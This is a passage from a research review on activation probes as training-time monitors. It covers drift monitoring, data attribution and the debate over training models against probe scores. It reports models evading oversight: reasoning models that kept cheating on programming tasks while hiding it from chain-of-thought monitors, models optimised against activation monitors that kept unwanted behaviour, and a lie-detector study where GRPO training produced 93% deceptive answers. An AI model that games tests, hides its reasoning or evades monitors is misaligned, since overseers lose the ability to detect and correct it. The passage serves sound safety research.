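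Harmless training can move the readings too. Two Llama runs drifted almost equally along the main axis, but their misalignment rates were 4.0% and 29.2%. To test whether the monitor could distinguish such cases, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on reckless advice about extreme sports and, separately, on sensible answers to the same prompts. On Llama, the sensible answers produced 72% as much drift as the reckless ones but only 21% as much predicted misalignment. Across all four models, the monitors missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, although on Qwen they missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

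The monitor gave little advance warning. In four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised its first alarm before the measured rate crossed 6%. In 16 it did so at the same checkpoint, and in the other four it did so afterwards. The monitor can save a developer from running behavioural tests at every checkpoint, but it usually can't predict that the rate will cross 6% at a later one.

### Where the monitor needs refitting

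All the dangerous test checkpoints came from the two datasets of harmful advice, and the monitors' original fitting data included bad medical advice. Nghiem and colleagues therefore refitted the monitors without any advice data. The refitted monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the fitting data included the extreme-sports runs and 68.0% when it did not.

This failure occurs partly because a random forest predicts averages of the rates in its fitting data, so it can't predict a rate higher than the highest one there. Without the extreme-sports runs, the fitting data for Qwen and Gemma had no checkpoints above 6%, so their monitors could never raise an alarm. A monitor of this kind that is fitted only on harmless runs will never raise one either.

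Changes to the model or the training method also caused errors:

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | A lower threshold (8.9% missed) |
| Phi-4, a 14B model not used for fitting | 0% | Nothing needed |
| Qwen2.5 14B, not used for fitting | 100% | Refitting on that model (16.4% missed) |
| A starting model that was already misaligned | 100% | Refitting gave poor results |

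Under full fine-tuning the AUC was still 0.931, so the monitor ranked checkpoints well but its threshold was no longer suitable, as with many of the transferred probes that Shire and Kim tested. The lower threshold in the table shows how well the monitor could have performed, but finding it required misalignment labels from the new runs. The last failure occurs because the formula measures change since the start of the run. If the starting model is already misaligned, its drift at the first checkpoint is zero, the same as for a safe model.

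Harmless drift accumulates over long runs and can cause false alarms. When the researchers trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on drift along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, although none was dangerous. A version that also used the number of training steps flagged at most 2.8% on any of the four models, and it still caught every dangerous checkpoint in an equally long run on financial advice.

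### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

A developer who doesn't know which trait to track can examine the whole change in activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) did this for 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. One model had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations, δ, at each of the first five tokens.

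These differences revealed the subject of the training even though the web texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers used Patchscope to translate δ into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant, depending on the type of model. Adding δ to the activations while the model answered ordinary prompts made it write text like its training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista, the cat-loving model offered "cozy cat coffee".

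The researchers then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With up to five test prompts, the agent identified at least the broad subject or aim for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 test prompts.

To see why the trace exists, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along δ with the original model's:

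h′ = h_tuned − ((h_tuned − h_original)·δ̂)δ̂

where δ̂ is δ scaled to length 1. The model then predicted its fine-tuning data less well. On ordinary text, two of three models improved. The researchers conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking makes all of them easier to predict, and the model applies that push to unrelated text as well.

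Such a shortcut doesn't work in broad training, because one constant push can't help with code, poetry and medical questions at once. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training. Mixing general web text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces sharply, even at one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data. At equal parts, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject of the fine-tuning. Mixing sometimes interfered with the intended learning, and one Llama model learned the false facts less well.

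Trait monitoring may be less reliable in a company's post-training than in Nghiem and colleagues' experiments. Their dangerous runs used 1,000 examples from a single dataset, and this kind of training leaves strong traces. A company's post-training mixes many tasks, so a harmful change there might produce much weaker drift. No one has yet tested the seven-direction monitor on such a run.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

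Activation differences can also help developers find the cause of a change they have already noticed. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire studied a fault that arose during the ordinary post-training of OLMo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused requests such as writing false rumours about a competitor. After DPO, it often complied, but only if the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

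Xiao and Aranguri extended the persona-vector approach to find the preference pairs responsible. They collected 150 prompts that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered, and computed

b = average of [h(x, y_DPO) − h(x, y_SFT)]

where h is the earlier checkpoint's average activation over a response, and the two responses come from the later and earlier checkpoints. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activation on the rejected response from the activation on the preferred one. They then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference with b. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

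To test the ranking, they changed the data and repeated the DPO training. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses on 120 separate prompts by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly lowered mathematics performance. The preference data came from 20 language models, and removing the data from the four worst models reduced harmful responses by 84%.

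Two other ranking methods, one using a language-model judge and the other using gradients, did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. The probe did best when they removed 30,000, and running it on the full dataset cost about $30, compared with about $500 and $320 for the other two. Retraining showed that the selected data contributed to the fault, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation between drift and behaviour. However, the method needs examples of the behaviour first. Xiao and Aranguri also grouped prompts and preference pairs without specifying a behaviour, and in one group the model complied with more harmful requests. They don't claim that this would have uncovered the role of formatting instructions.

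### When readings and answers develop separately

A reading can also settle long before the behaviour appears. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a large vector to the activations of one of them. They asked the model which sentence's activations they had altered, and trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activation at the point where the model would reply.

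After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate for guessing among nine sentences. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe's accuracy therefore hardly changed while the model learned to answer. On the untrained model, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when it was trained on shuffled labels, so even random weights carried some of the information forward.

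The size of the gap depended on the test. When the researchers altered the activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%. They also chose the main setting because it gave the finished model its best score. The result still shows that a probe can decode information that the model does not use, as with the Pythia model that often gave the wrong item while a probe could find the right one. A developer who followed only the probe would have concluded that the ability appeared almost at once.

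In a fine-tuned model, a gap between readings and answers can hide a harmful change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used Nghiem and colleagues' code to monitor Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice in the data. In both models, the readings moved further as that share rose. Llama's answers changed too. Qwen, which reasons in writing before it answers, answered no worse than a model trained on correct advice until harmful advice made up 90% of the data.

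When Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, its answers worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, closely matching the readings. With only the default setting tested, the readings would have looked like false alarms, because a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much, so the content of the reasoning accounts for only part of the effect.

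### Reading a moving or flat trace

A moving trace shows that training changed the activations along the chosen direction, but some of that movement may come from fine-tuning of any kind. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, and measured how the activations on 50 neutral prompts shifted. One shared axis accounted for about half the length of the shifts. Even after the researchers removed this axis, behaviourally opposite traits were no more likely than random pairs to shift the activations in opposite directions.

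A developer should compare the training run with a control run of the same length on harmless data, and treat only the change in readings beyond the control's as a possible warning. If the readings change but the model's answers don't, the developer should vary the behavioural test, for example by switching off reasoning or adding a formatting instruction, before deciding that the warning was false.

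A flat trace is weaker evidence that nothing changed. The behaviour may depend on a direction that the developer isn't tracking, or appear only on certain inputs. The fault in OLMo 2 appeared only when a prompt contained both a harmful request and a formatting instruction, and neutral prompts contain neither. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden triggers, which the monitor could miss for the same reason.

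The model may also come to represent the trait along a different direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors throughout the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Vectors from the first 0.22% of training had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Yet adding early vectors to the fully post-trained model still made it express the traits more strongly. A direction can therefore keep its effect on behaviour even after the direction that separates the model's evil and harmless responses has largely changed. Recomputing the direction at a few checkpoints would reveal this change.

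Readings can stay flat through a change for many reasons, so a developer should run some behavioural tests on a fixed schedule, whatever the readings show. The schedule matters most early in a run. In Nghiem and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models, the drift reached its full size within ten steps, by the first saved checkpoint.

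## Deciding whether to train on a probe's score

The monitors described so far were only used to observe training, but a developer can also train on a probe's score to change what the model learns. This is most attractive for faults that are hard to see in the output. A grader can usually recognise a toxic reply by reading it, but a lie that the grader can't check looks like an honest answer. A deception probe might still tell the two apart. The drawback is that training on the score may make it a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law).

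Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes an early attempt to train on a probe's score. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and training on human ratings can encourage it because raters often prefer answers that agree with them. They fitted a sycophancy probe to a reward model, a separate network that stands in for human raters during training, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Optimising for the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. Wehner and Fritz, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, cite this as early evidence that penalising a probe's score can change behaviour. But the probe was fitted to the reward model, not the model being trained, so the result provides little evidence about whether a probe on the trained model itself would keep working.

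### Four ways a reading can enter training

The methods differ mainly in how directly an update can change the activations that the probe reads.

The least direct way to train on readings is to use them to choose or label data. The developer scores a set of responses before training, then removes the worst ones or marks the better response in each pair as preferred. Xiao and Aranguri's filtering of OLMo 2's preference data worked this way, and so does labelling data with a lie detector. The scores never change during training, so the model can't improve them by changing its activations, but it can still learn the detector's mistakes. If a probe gives low scores to calmly worded lies, the developer will mark those lies as preferred.

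In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses, so the developer needs new scores throughout the run. The developer can run each response through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe to that copy's activations, as Prasad and colleagues did. The model being trained can then raise its reward only by writing different text.

The developer can instead take the readings from the model in training and subtract them from its reward. For a response y with task reward R_task(y) and probe score p(y), the total reward is

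R(y) = R_task(y) − λ·p(y)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Standard reinforcement learning for language models then changes the weights in the direction given by the average of

(R(y) − R̄)·∇log π(y)

Here π(y) is the model's probability of writing y, R̄ is the average reward, and ∇log π(y) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. R(y) is only a number that scales this change.

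Suppose two responses both earn 1 point for the task, and the probe gives them deception scores of 0.8 and 0.2. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, their rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. The update makes the first response less likely and the second more likely, because their rewards fall below and above the average of 0.5, but it has no term for producing the first response with different activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review from the research group Aether, credits the general proof to Taufeeque and colleagues.

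This protection is incomplete because all responses depend on the same weights, so an update that makes some responses more likely also changes the activations on others. If that change happens to lower the scores of deceptive responses, those responses then receive more reward and may become more common.

According to the Aether review, Taufeeque and colleagues found that honest results became more likely when they raised both the probe penalty and the KL penalty. With large enough penalties, all four of their models passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat. The review also describes an experiment by other researchers in which a model solving programming problems had access to the code that graded it. A penalty from a probe with only about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating in every run, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

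The most direct method puts the probe's score into the loss and lets the gradient pass through it:

L = L_task + λ·p(h), where p(h) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The gradient of the score with respect to the activation is

∂p/∂h = p(1 − p)·w

so each update pushes the activation h directly against the probe's weights w. In supervised fine-tuning, the training text is fixed, and the model can't lower the penalty on that text by writing something better. It can only process the same text with different activations. Whether its own answers improve depends on how that change generalises.

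In some experiments, models that researchers optimised directly against an activation monitor kept the unwanted behaviour while the monitor stayed quiet.

### Whether developers should do this at all

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on the tools they use to find out. He says developers need those tools to discover misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

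Mowshowitz's main evidence is an OpenAI study of reasoning models that cheated on programming tasks. A second model monitored their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI penalised the reasoning models when the monitor found signs of cheating. Early in training, the penalty produced a more capable model that cheated no more than the baseline. With further training, the model went back to cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

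Mowshowitz also applies the warning to indirect uses. If developers fix only the problems that a monitor finds, they may gradually select for problems that it misses. OpenAI raised the same concern but had found no empirical evidence of the effect.

The study is weaker evidence about probes than about written reasoning. If a model stops writing down its plan to cheat, no monitor that reads only the reasoning can recover the plan. But the model may still need to compute the plan internally, and if it does, a developer can fit a new probe to the model's activations. The Aether review gives this as a reason to treat training on probes as less dangerous than training on chains of thought.

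A simple probability argument supports Mowshowitz without relying on any particular kind of monitor. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* assumes that training removes every misaligned model the monitor catches and favours neither aligned models nor misaligned ones the monitor misses. Then

P(missed after training) = P(missed) / (P(aligned) + P(missed))

Suppose that without the penalty, a training run has a 70% chance of producing an aligned model, a 20% chance of producing a misaligned model that the monitor catches, and a 10% chance of producing a misaligned model that the monitor misses. With the penalty, the chance of an aligned model rises to 70/80, or 87.5%, but the chance of a misaligned model that the monitor misses also rises, from 10% to 12.5%. A developer who cares mainly about undetected misalignment is worse off with the penalty, because without it they could have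 caught the misaligned models in the 20% case and withheld them. According to the post, this calculation is incomplete because it leaves out how the training generalises.

Generalisation is the main point of disagreement. A model can lower its score by changing its behaviour or by changing the feature the probe reads, and training tends to find whichever is easier. Neel Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that a probe therefore doesn't have to be unbreakable. If the model can do well on the task by behaving as intended, breaking the probe only has to be harder than learning the intended behaviour. But if the task rewards the behaviour the probe detects, breaking the probe may be the only way to do well, so the probe has to be much more robust.

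This suggests two questions to ask before a run. The first is whether the model uses the feature for other tasks. A feature that carries factual knowledge is hard to change without harming the many answers that depend on it, whereas a feature that reflects tone is probably easier to change. The second is whether the good behaviour is easy to learn. The Aether review uses this to explain why Prasad and colleagues succeeded in reducing hallucinations. A model can easily learn to give the facts it has stored and otherwise answer "I don't know", so training puts little pressure on it to fool the probe.

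Steven Byrnes accepts Mowshowitz's conclusion for ordinary language-model training but thinks a different design might avoid the problem. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) compares this design to human compassion, which responds to what a person believes about a friend's suffering even when the friend is far away. Byrnes argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and that rewards directly change only the desires. A reading of the beliefs can therefore influence the reward without creating a gradient that directly undermines the reading. He later added that this is not a complete defence, because reinforcement could still favour a deceptive plan that happened to avoid detection. Language models also lack the separation his argument requires.

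Nanda thinks researchers should find out how well such training works before deciding whether to use it. Some goals may be much easier to specify with internal readings than with outputs, such as good behaviour that does not depend on the model detecting that it is being watched. He adds that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations.

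Nanda was partly responding to criticism of Goodfire. Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability tools to predict what a model would learn from a training example, then intervening to change what it learns. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) supports such work on practical grounds, arguing that editing a network's internals by hand is so difficult that changing them will probably require training.

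Nanda considers the loss of an independent test the strongest objection. One commenter on his post argued that companies will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test for this, and that one kind of interpretability tool may keep working when another fails. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) accepts that training on proxies such as a monitor's score partly rewards hidden misbehaviour, although it tentatively favours more of this training. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large this effect is, and experiments can measure that.

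### Two toxicity experiments

Wehner and Fritz compared the least direct method with the most direct one. They used the base version of Gemma 3 1B because the instruction-tuned version rarely wrote anything toxic. The model replied to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public comments. A separate classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, scored each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted a reply as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

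The researchers fitted each probe on 500 replies, using the average activation over each reply at layer 20. They used some probes to guide the training and held out two others. After training, they also fitted two new probes to the trained model's activations.

In the first experiment, the base model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The researchers marked the reply with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. For comparison, they also made pairs using the text classifier's scores. They then trained the model with the usual DPO loss:

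−log σ(β·[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. The trained model gives a reply probability π, and the base model gives it probability π_ref. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

| Source of the preference labels | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes | Perplexity, comments | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
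|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 | 41.78 | 37.18 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 41.35 | 37.03 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 41.42 | 36.91 |

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, hardly differed between the three versions, so none of them became less toxic by losing much more general ability than the others.

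The text classifier seems to have reduced toxicity the most, but the test used only 100 comments, so the difference between 11 and 14 toxic replies could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours the classifier, because the same classifier judged the final replies.

More surprisingly, both kinds of probe did worse after training guided by the text classifier than after training guided by probes. If optimising against probes had damaged them, the opposite should have happened.

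In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss:

L = L_LM + λ·p(h)

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, λ was 1, and h was the average activation over all tokens in a training batch. The probe's weights stayed fixed. The aim was to let the model learn from unfiltered text without becoming as toxic as that text. Before this training, 22% of its replies were toxic.

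| Penalty | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes | Perplexity, comments | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 33.28 | 34.20 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 33.45 | 33.90 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 | 33.57 | 34.00 |

The penalty reduced toxic replies by only three in 100, and in a separate comparison, raising λ from 1 to as much as 1,000 didn't consistently reduce them further. The objective may explain this. Its first term rewards the model for predicting toxic comments, and its second rewards it for having activations that look harmless while it does so. The loss is lowest when the model does both, and doing both doesn't require polite replies.

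When the loss included one probe, that probe's AUC fell the most, from 0.974 to 0.942. The held-out probes' AUC fell less, and retrained probes did slightly better than without the penalty. This pattern would make sense if training had moved activations mainly along the penalised direction and left toxicity easy to read along others, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that the penalty lowers the probe's scores on all replies while mostly keeping their order. If so, resetting the threshold would restore much of the probe's accuracy.

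### Explaining the preference result

Wehner and Fritz propose that DPO preserved the probes because the model had to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. On this account, training encouraged the model to keep the features that the probe read when a probe chose the pairs, but not when a text classifier chose them.

The training procedure gives this explanation only limited support. The researchers scored all the pairs on the base model before training began, and the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the replies, not the trained model's activations. Training therefore didn't reward the model for either preserving or abandoning the probe's direction. A weaker version of the explanation could still be right. Because a linear probe labelled the replies, its direction can separate the preferred ones from the rejected ones. The model might learn the preference by using this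 existing direction, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The small number of toxic replies is a simpler explanation for part of the result. If the AUCs come from the same 100 test replies, the model trained with the text classifier provided only 11 toxic ones. Moving one of those 11 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 1/11, or about 0.09, which is more than the 0.072 gap between the held-out probes after training with the classifier and after training with one probe. By a standard approximation, the AUC of 0.866 has a standard error of about 0.07. The gap between the retrained probes (0.770 and 0.992) is harder to attribute to the choice of test replies, but the researchers ran each experiment with only one random seed and describe the results as noisy.

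The retrained probes' score of 0.770 is also only weak evidence that toxicity had become harder to read. The held-out probes reached 0.866 on the same model, so a linear direction that good existed, but the retrained probes didn't find it. They may have had too few toxic examples, since 500 replies from a model with an 11% toxicity rate would include about 55, compared with about 115 from the base model.

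The remaining toxic replies may also have been less typical, though this is unlikely to explain everything. Training with the text classifier removes the replies that the classifier scores as most toxic, and the same classifier then labels the rest. Many of those labelled toxic may score just above the 0.5 cut-off, where the probes would have difficulty too. By similar reasoning, training guided by a probe should leave behind the toxic replies that the probe misses, yet the training probes still scored 0.977 or more.

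Finally, training on a text monitor can degrade probes that were not used in the training. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, also from Aether, describes experiments in which Qwen3-8B could cheat on programming tasks and received a penalty from either a language-model monitor or a probe. Penalties from weaker text monitors tended to make the probes worse at separating cheating from honest work. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, so they got worse because the model's writing changed, not because its internal representations did.

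The same thing could have happened to Wehner and Fritz's probes. But those experiments used one model and one task, and most monitors became slightly worse even in control runs without a penalty. Repeating the training with several seeds and testing on a larger, fixed set of toxic replies would show whether the drop is real. A control run of DPO on preferences unrelated to toxicity would show how much of it comes from the text classifier.

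### Updating the probe during training

A developer who uses a gradient penalty can keep the probe frozen or refit it as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared the two. The researchers trained two models that readily answered harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed, to be less harmful. They also trained Qwen3-14B to be more honest. At each step, the model wrote responses and the probe gave each token a score z, with positive scores indicating the unwanted property. For one probe, the loss was

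average of max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL

The first term is zero once a token's score is below −1, so training stops pushing the score lower. The KL penalty limits changes to the model's outputs on ordinary instructions.

With frozen probes, harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell much further when the researchers refitted the probe to the model's current activations after every update. Refitted probes also raised Qwen's honesty score on a test of lying under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. General ability fell by no more than 5% in the versions the researchers selected.

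The harmfulness results look better than they are. At most 1% of the selected models' responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and a large share, especially from Mistral, was broken or repetitive text. Such text is harmless, but developers don't want it from a deployed model. A probe can penalise a bad response without specifying what the model should write instead. The honesty training didn't have this problem. Qwen's answers stayed coherent and often corrected false claims in the prompt.

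These results bear on a worry Nanda had raised a few months earlier. He expected regularly refitting the probe to be more effective than keeping it frozen, but also more dangerous, because it might eventually produce a model that no probe could read. He thought that after training with a frozen probe, a developer could probably just fit a new one.

Refitting was indeed more effective, but the damage he feared didn't appear. New linear probes on the selected models had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 before training) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training). However, some later layers became harder to read when the researchers replaced the probe after each update instead of adjusting the old one.

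These results are only partly reassuring. The runs lasted only 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and Nanda's concern was about what happens as the pressure accumulates. The AUCs also come from the best layer in each model and from existing labelled texts. They show that the trained models still distinguish harmful from harmless text when reading it, but not how well a probe would catch the harmful responses these models still write.

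### Training on several probes

If a model can easily satisfy one probe without improving, a developer might hope that ten would be harder to satisfy that way. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes, each on a different set of 500 replies, and the average cosine between their weights was 0.25. This low similarity is not very surprising, because 500 examples are too few to determine the 1,152 weights of a probe on this model well, and many different directions separate the examples about equally well.

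Using ten probes produced the highest AUCs in the DPO experiment, but didn't reduce toxicity further there or in the fine-tuning experiment. In the second experiment, applying the probes in turn gave an average toxicity of 34.75% across several values of λ, compared with 38.75% for averaging their scores and 39.25% for choosing one at random. The tests were too small to establish which method is best.

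Averaging is a weak safeguard in principle too. The average of ten linear scores is

w̄·h + b̄

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the ten sets of weights and offsets. This is just another linear probe. It is less noisy than any of the ten, but a model can lower its score by moving in a single direction. (Averaging the probabilities instead, as Wehner and Fritz did for the preference pairs, isn't exactly linear but behaves similarly.)

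Training against the average of ten probes also makes held-out probes less independent. Suppose the developer holds out an eleventh probe, all eleven have weights of the same length, and every pair has a cosine of 0.25. The held-out probe's cosine with the average of the other ten is then 0.25/√0.325, or about 0.44. Training against the average therefore puts more pressure on the held-out probe's direction than training against any one of the ten.

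A stricter rule is to require a low score from every probe, so that a response fails if any one of them flags it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used this rule with refitted probes. On the honesty test, training against one linear probe raised Qwen's score to 0.63, and training against sixteen raised it to 0.75. For harmfulness in Mistral, changing the number of probes from 1 to 64 made little difference. Extra probes may help with some properties, but refitting mattered more.

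### Keeping a detector out of the training

Daniel Kokotajlo, whom both Aether posts quote, proposes a different limit from Mowshowitz's. He thinks developers need some test of what a model is really thinking, and that they should never train on that test or anything remotely similar. This allows training on a probe if developers keep a sufficiently different detector out of training.

It is hard to know in advance which detectors are different enough. Two probes fitted to the same kind of data are an obvious risk, but *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against a probe could also degrade monitors that read only text. In one run that trained against a weak text monitor, the AUC of a much stronger one fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The model had started to describe all its answers in the same dubious way, so the stronger monitor rated honest work as more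 suspicious than before. Its ratings for cheating did not fall.

A developer should record a held-out detector's AUC, its average score on good behaviour, and its average score on bad behaviour, to see which average has changed. This requires examples labelled by some other means, such as tests that show whether a program really works.

In those experiments, the detectors that degraded mostly did so gradually, so checking them a few times during a run gives the developer a chance to stop the run. Each check can also make the held-out detector slightly less independent as a test, because the developer may adjust the run in response. A developer who keeps adjusting the run until that detector gives good scores is using it to select the model, and can no longer treat it as an independent test.

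## Using a lie detector to label training data

Wehner and Fritz regarded the probe-labelled preference pairs in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* as a proof of concept and left deception to further research. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of the research organisation FAR.AI had already tested a similar method on lies. Their method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers under some settings and one that lied in 93% under others.

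### DolusChat and its detector

Cundy and Gleave used several commercial language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. In each one, a system prompt gives an AI assistant a role and a list of facts, including one it has a reason to hide. A user asks a question that touches on that fact, and the example includes a truthful answer and a deceptive one. For instance, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

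Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if the context directly contradicts it. The dataset's own annotations are broader. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reused the data, these annotations classify the lies as omissions, fabrications or exaggerations.

The researchers set aside 5% of the examples for the detector and another 5% for the final evaluation, and trained on the remaining 58,500. The detector is a logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read at the last token of the answer. Its AUC was 0.993. It caught about 68% of lies at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% at a threshold that flagged 1%. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of truthful answers. A detector built from SAE features with labels related to deception did worse, with an AUC of 0.903.

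The main experiments all use the same kind of probe and vary only its threshold, so a higher true positive rate (TPR) here means a stricter threshold, not a better probe.

### Turning flags into preferences

SOLiD assumes two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers can't recognise lies and tend to prefer them, because a lie can promise more than the truth. Expensive labellers recognise lies and reject them. The developer sends an answer to an expensive labeller only if the detector flags it.

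Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds with fixed rewards: +2 for an undetected lie, +1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. They then chose the preferred answer in each pair at random, with probability

P(lie preferred) = e^R_lie / (e^R_lie + e^R_truth)

For an undetected lie this is e²/(e² + e), or 73%. For a detected lie it is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e), or 12%. The paper gives 5% for a detected lie, but its stated rewards imply 12%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that uses the same rewards, also gives 12%.

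Cundy and Gleave fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the preferred answers to get a reference model, then trained it further with either DPO or GRPO. DPO trained the model directly on the labelled pairs. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the labels. The language model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The detector therefore affected the language model only through the labels. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human judgements 91% of the time.

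### When honesty should pay

Suppose the detector catches a share t of lies, and the model can't tell which ones. Its expected reward for lying is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The truth earns 1, so honesty pays once t exceeds one third. At a detection rate of 70%, lying earns −0.1 on average.

The preference labels show a similar pattern. A lie is the preferred response in a pair with probability 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t, where t is the detection rate. This probability falls below one half once t exceeds about 0.38, and it is only about 0.3 when t is 0.7.

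The same formula shows why a developer might want a detector. Cundy and Gleave consider a dataset of 120,000 answers in which one in ten is a lie. A detector fitted on 300 lies catches 80% of the remaining lies and flags 5% of truthful answers. Finding the 300 lies takes 3,000 expensive labels, and checking the flagged answers takes another 15,000. With this detector, lying earns 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4. If the developer spent the same 18,000 labels on random checks instead, they would cover 15% of the answers, and lying would earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55, more than telling the truth earns.

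In the main experiment, half of the answers were lies, so the detector had no such advantage. The method needed about 54,600 expensive labels. Using that many labels to check a random 45% of the answers would also have made honesty more rewarding than lying.

### Why GRPO learned to lie

The calculation predicts honest models at any detection rate above roughly one third. DPO's results came fairly close to this prediction, but GRPO's did not. The table compares the original model with three trained models whose answers Cundy and Gleave examined in detail, each on 100 prompts.

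| Model | TPR of the detector used for labelling | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The change under GRPO was abrupt. Below a TPR of about 70% to 75%, the share of deceptive answers jumped to over 85%.

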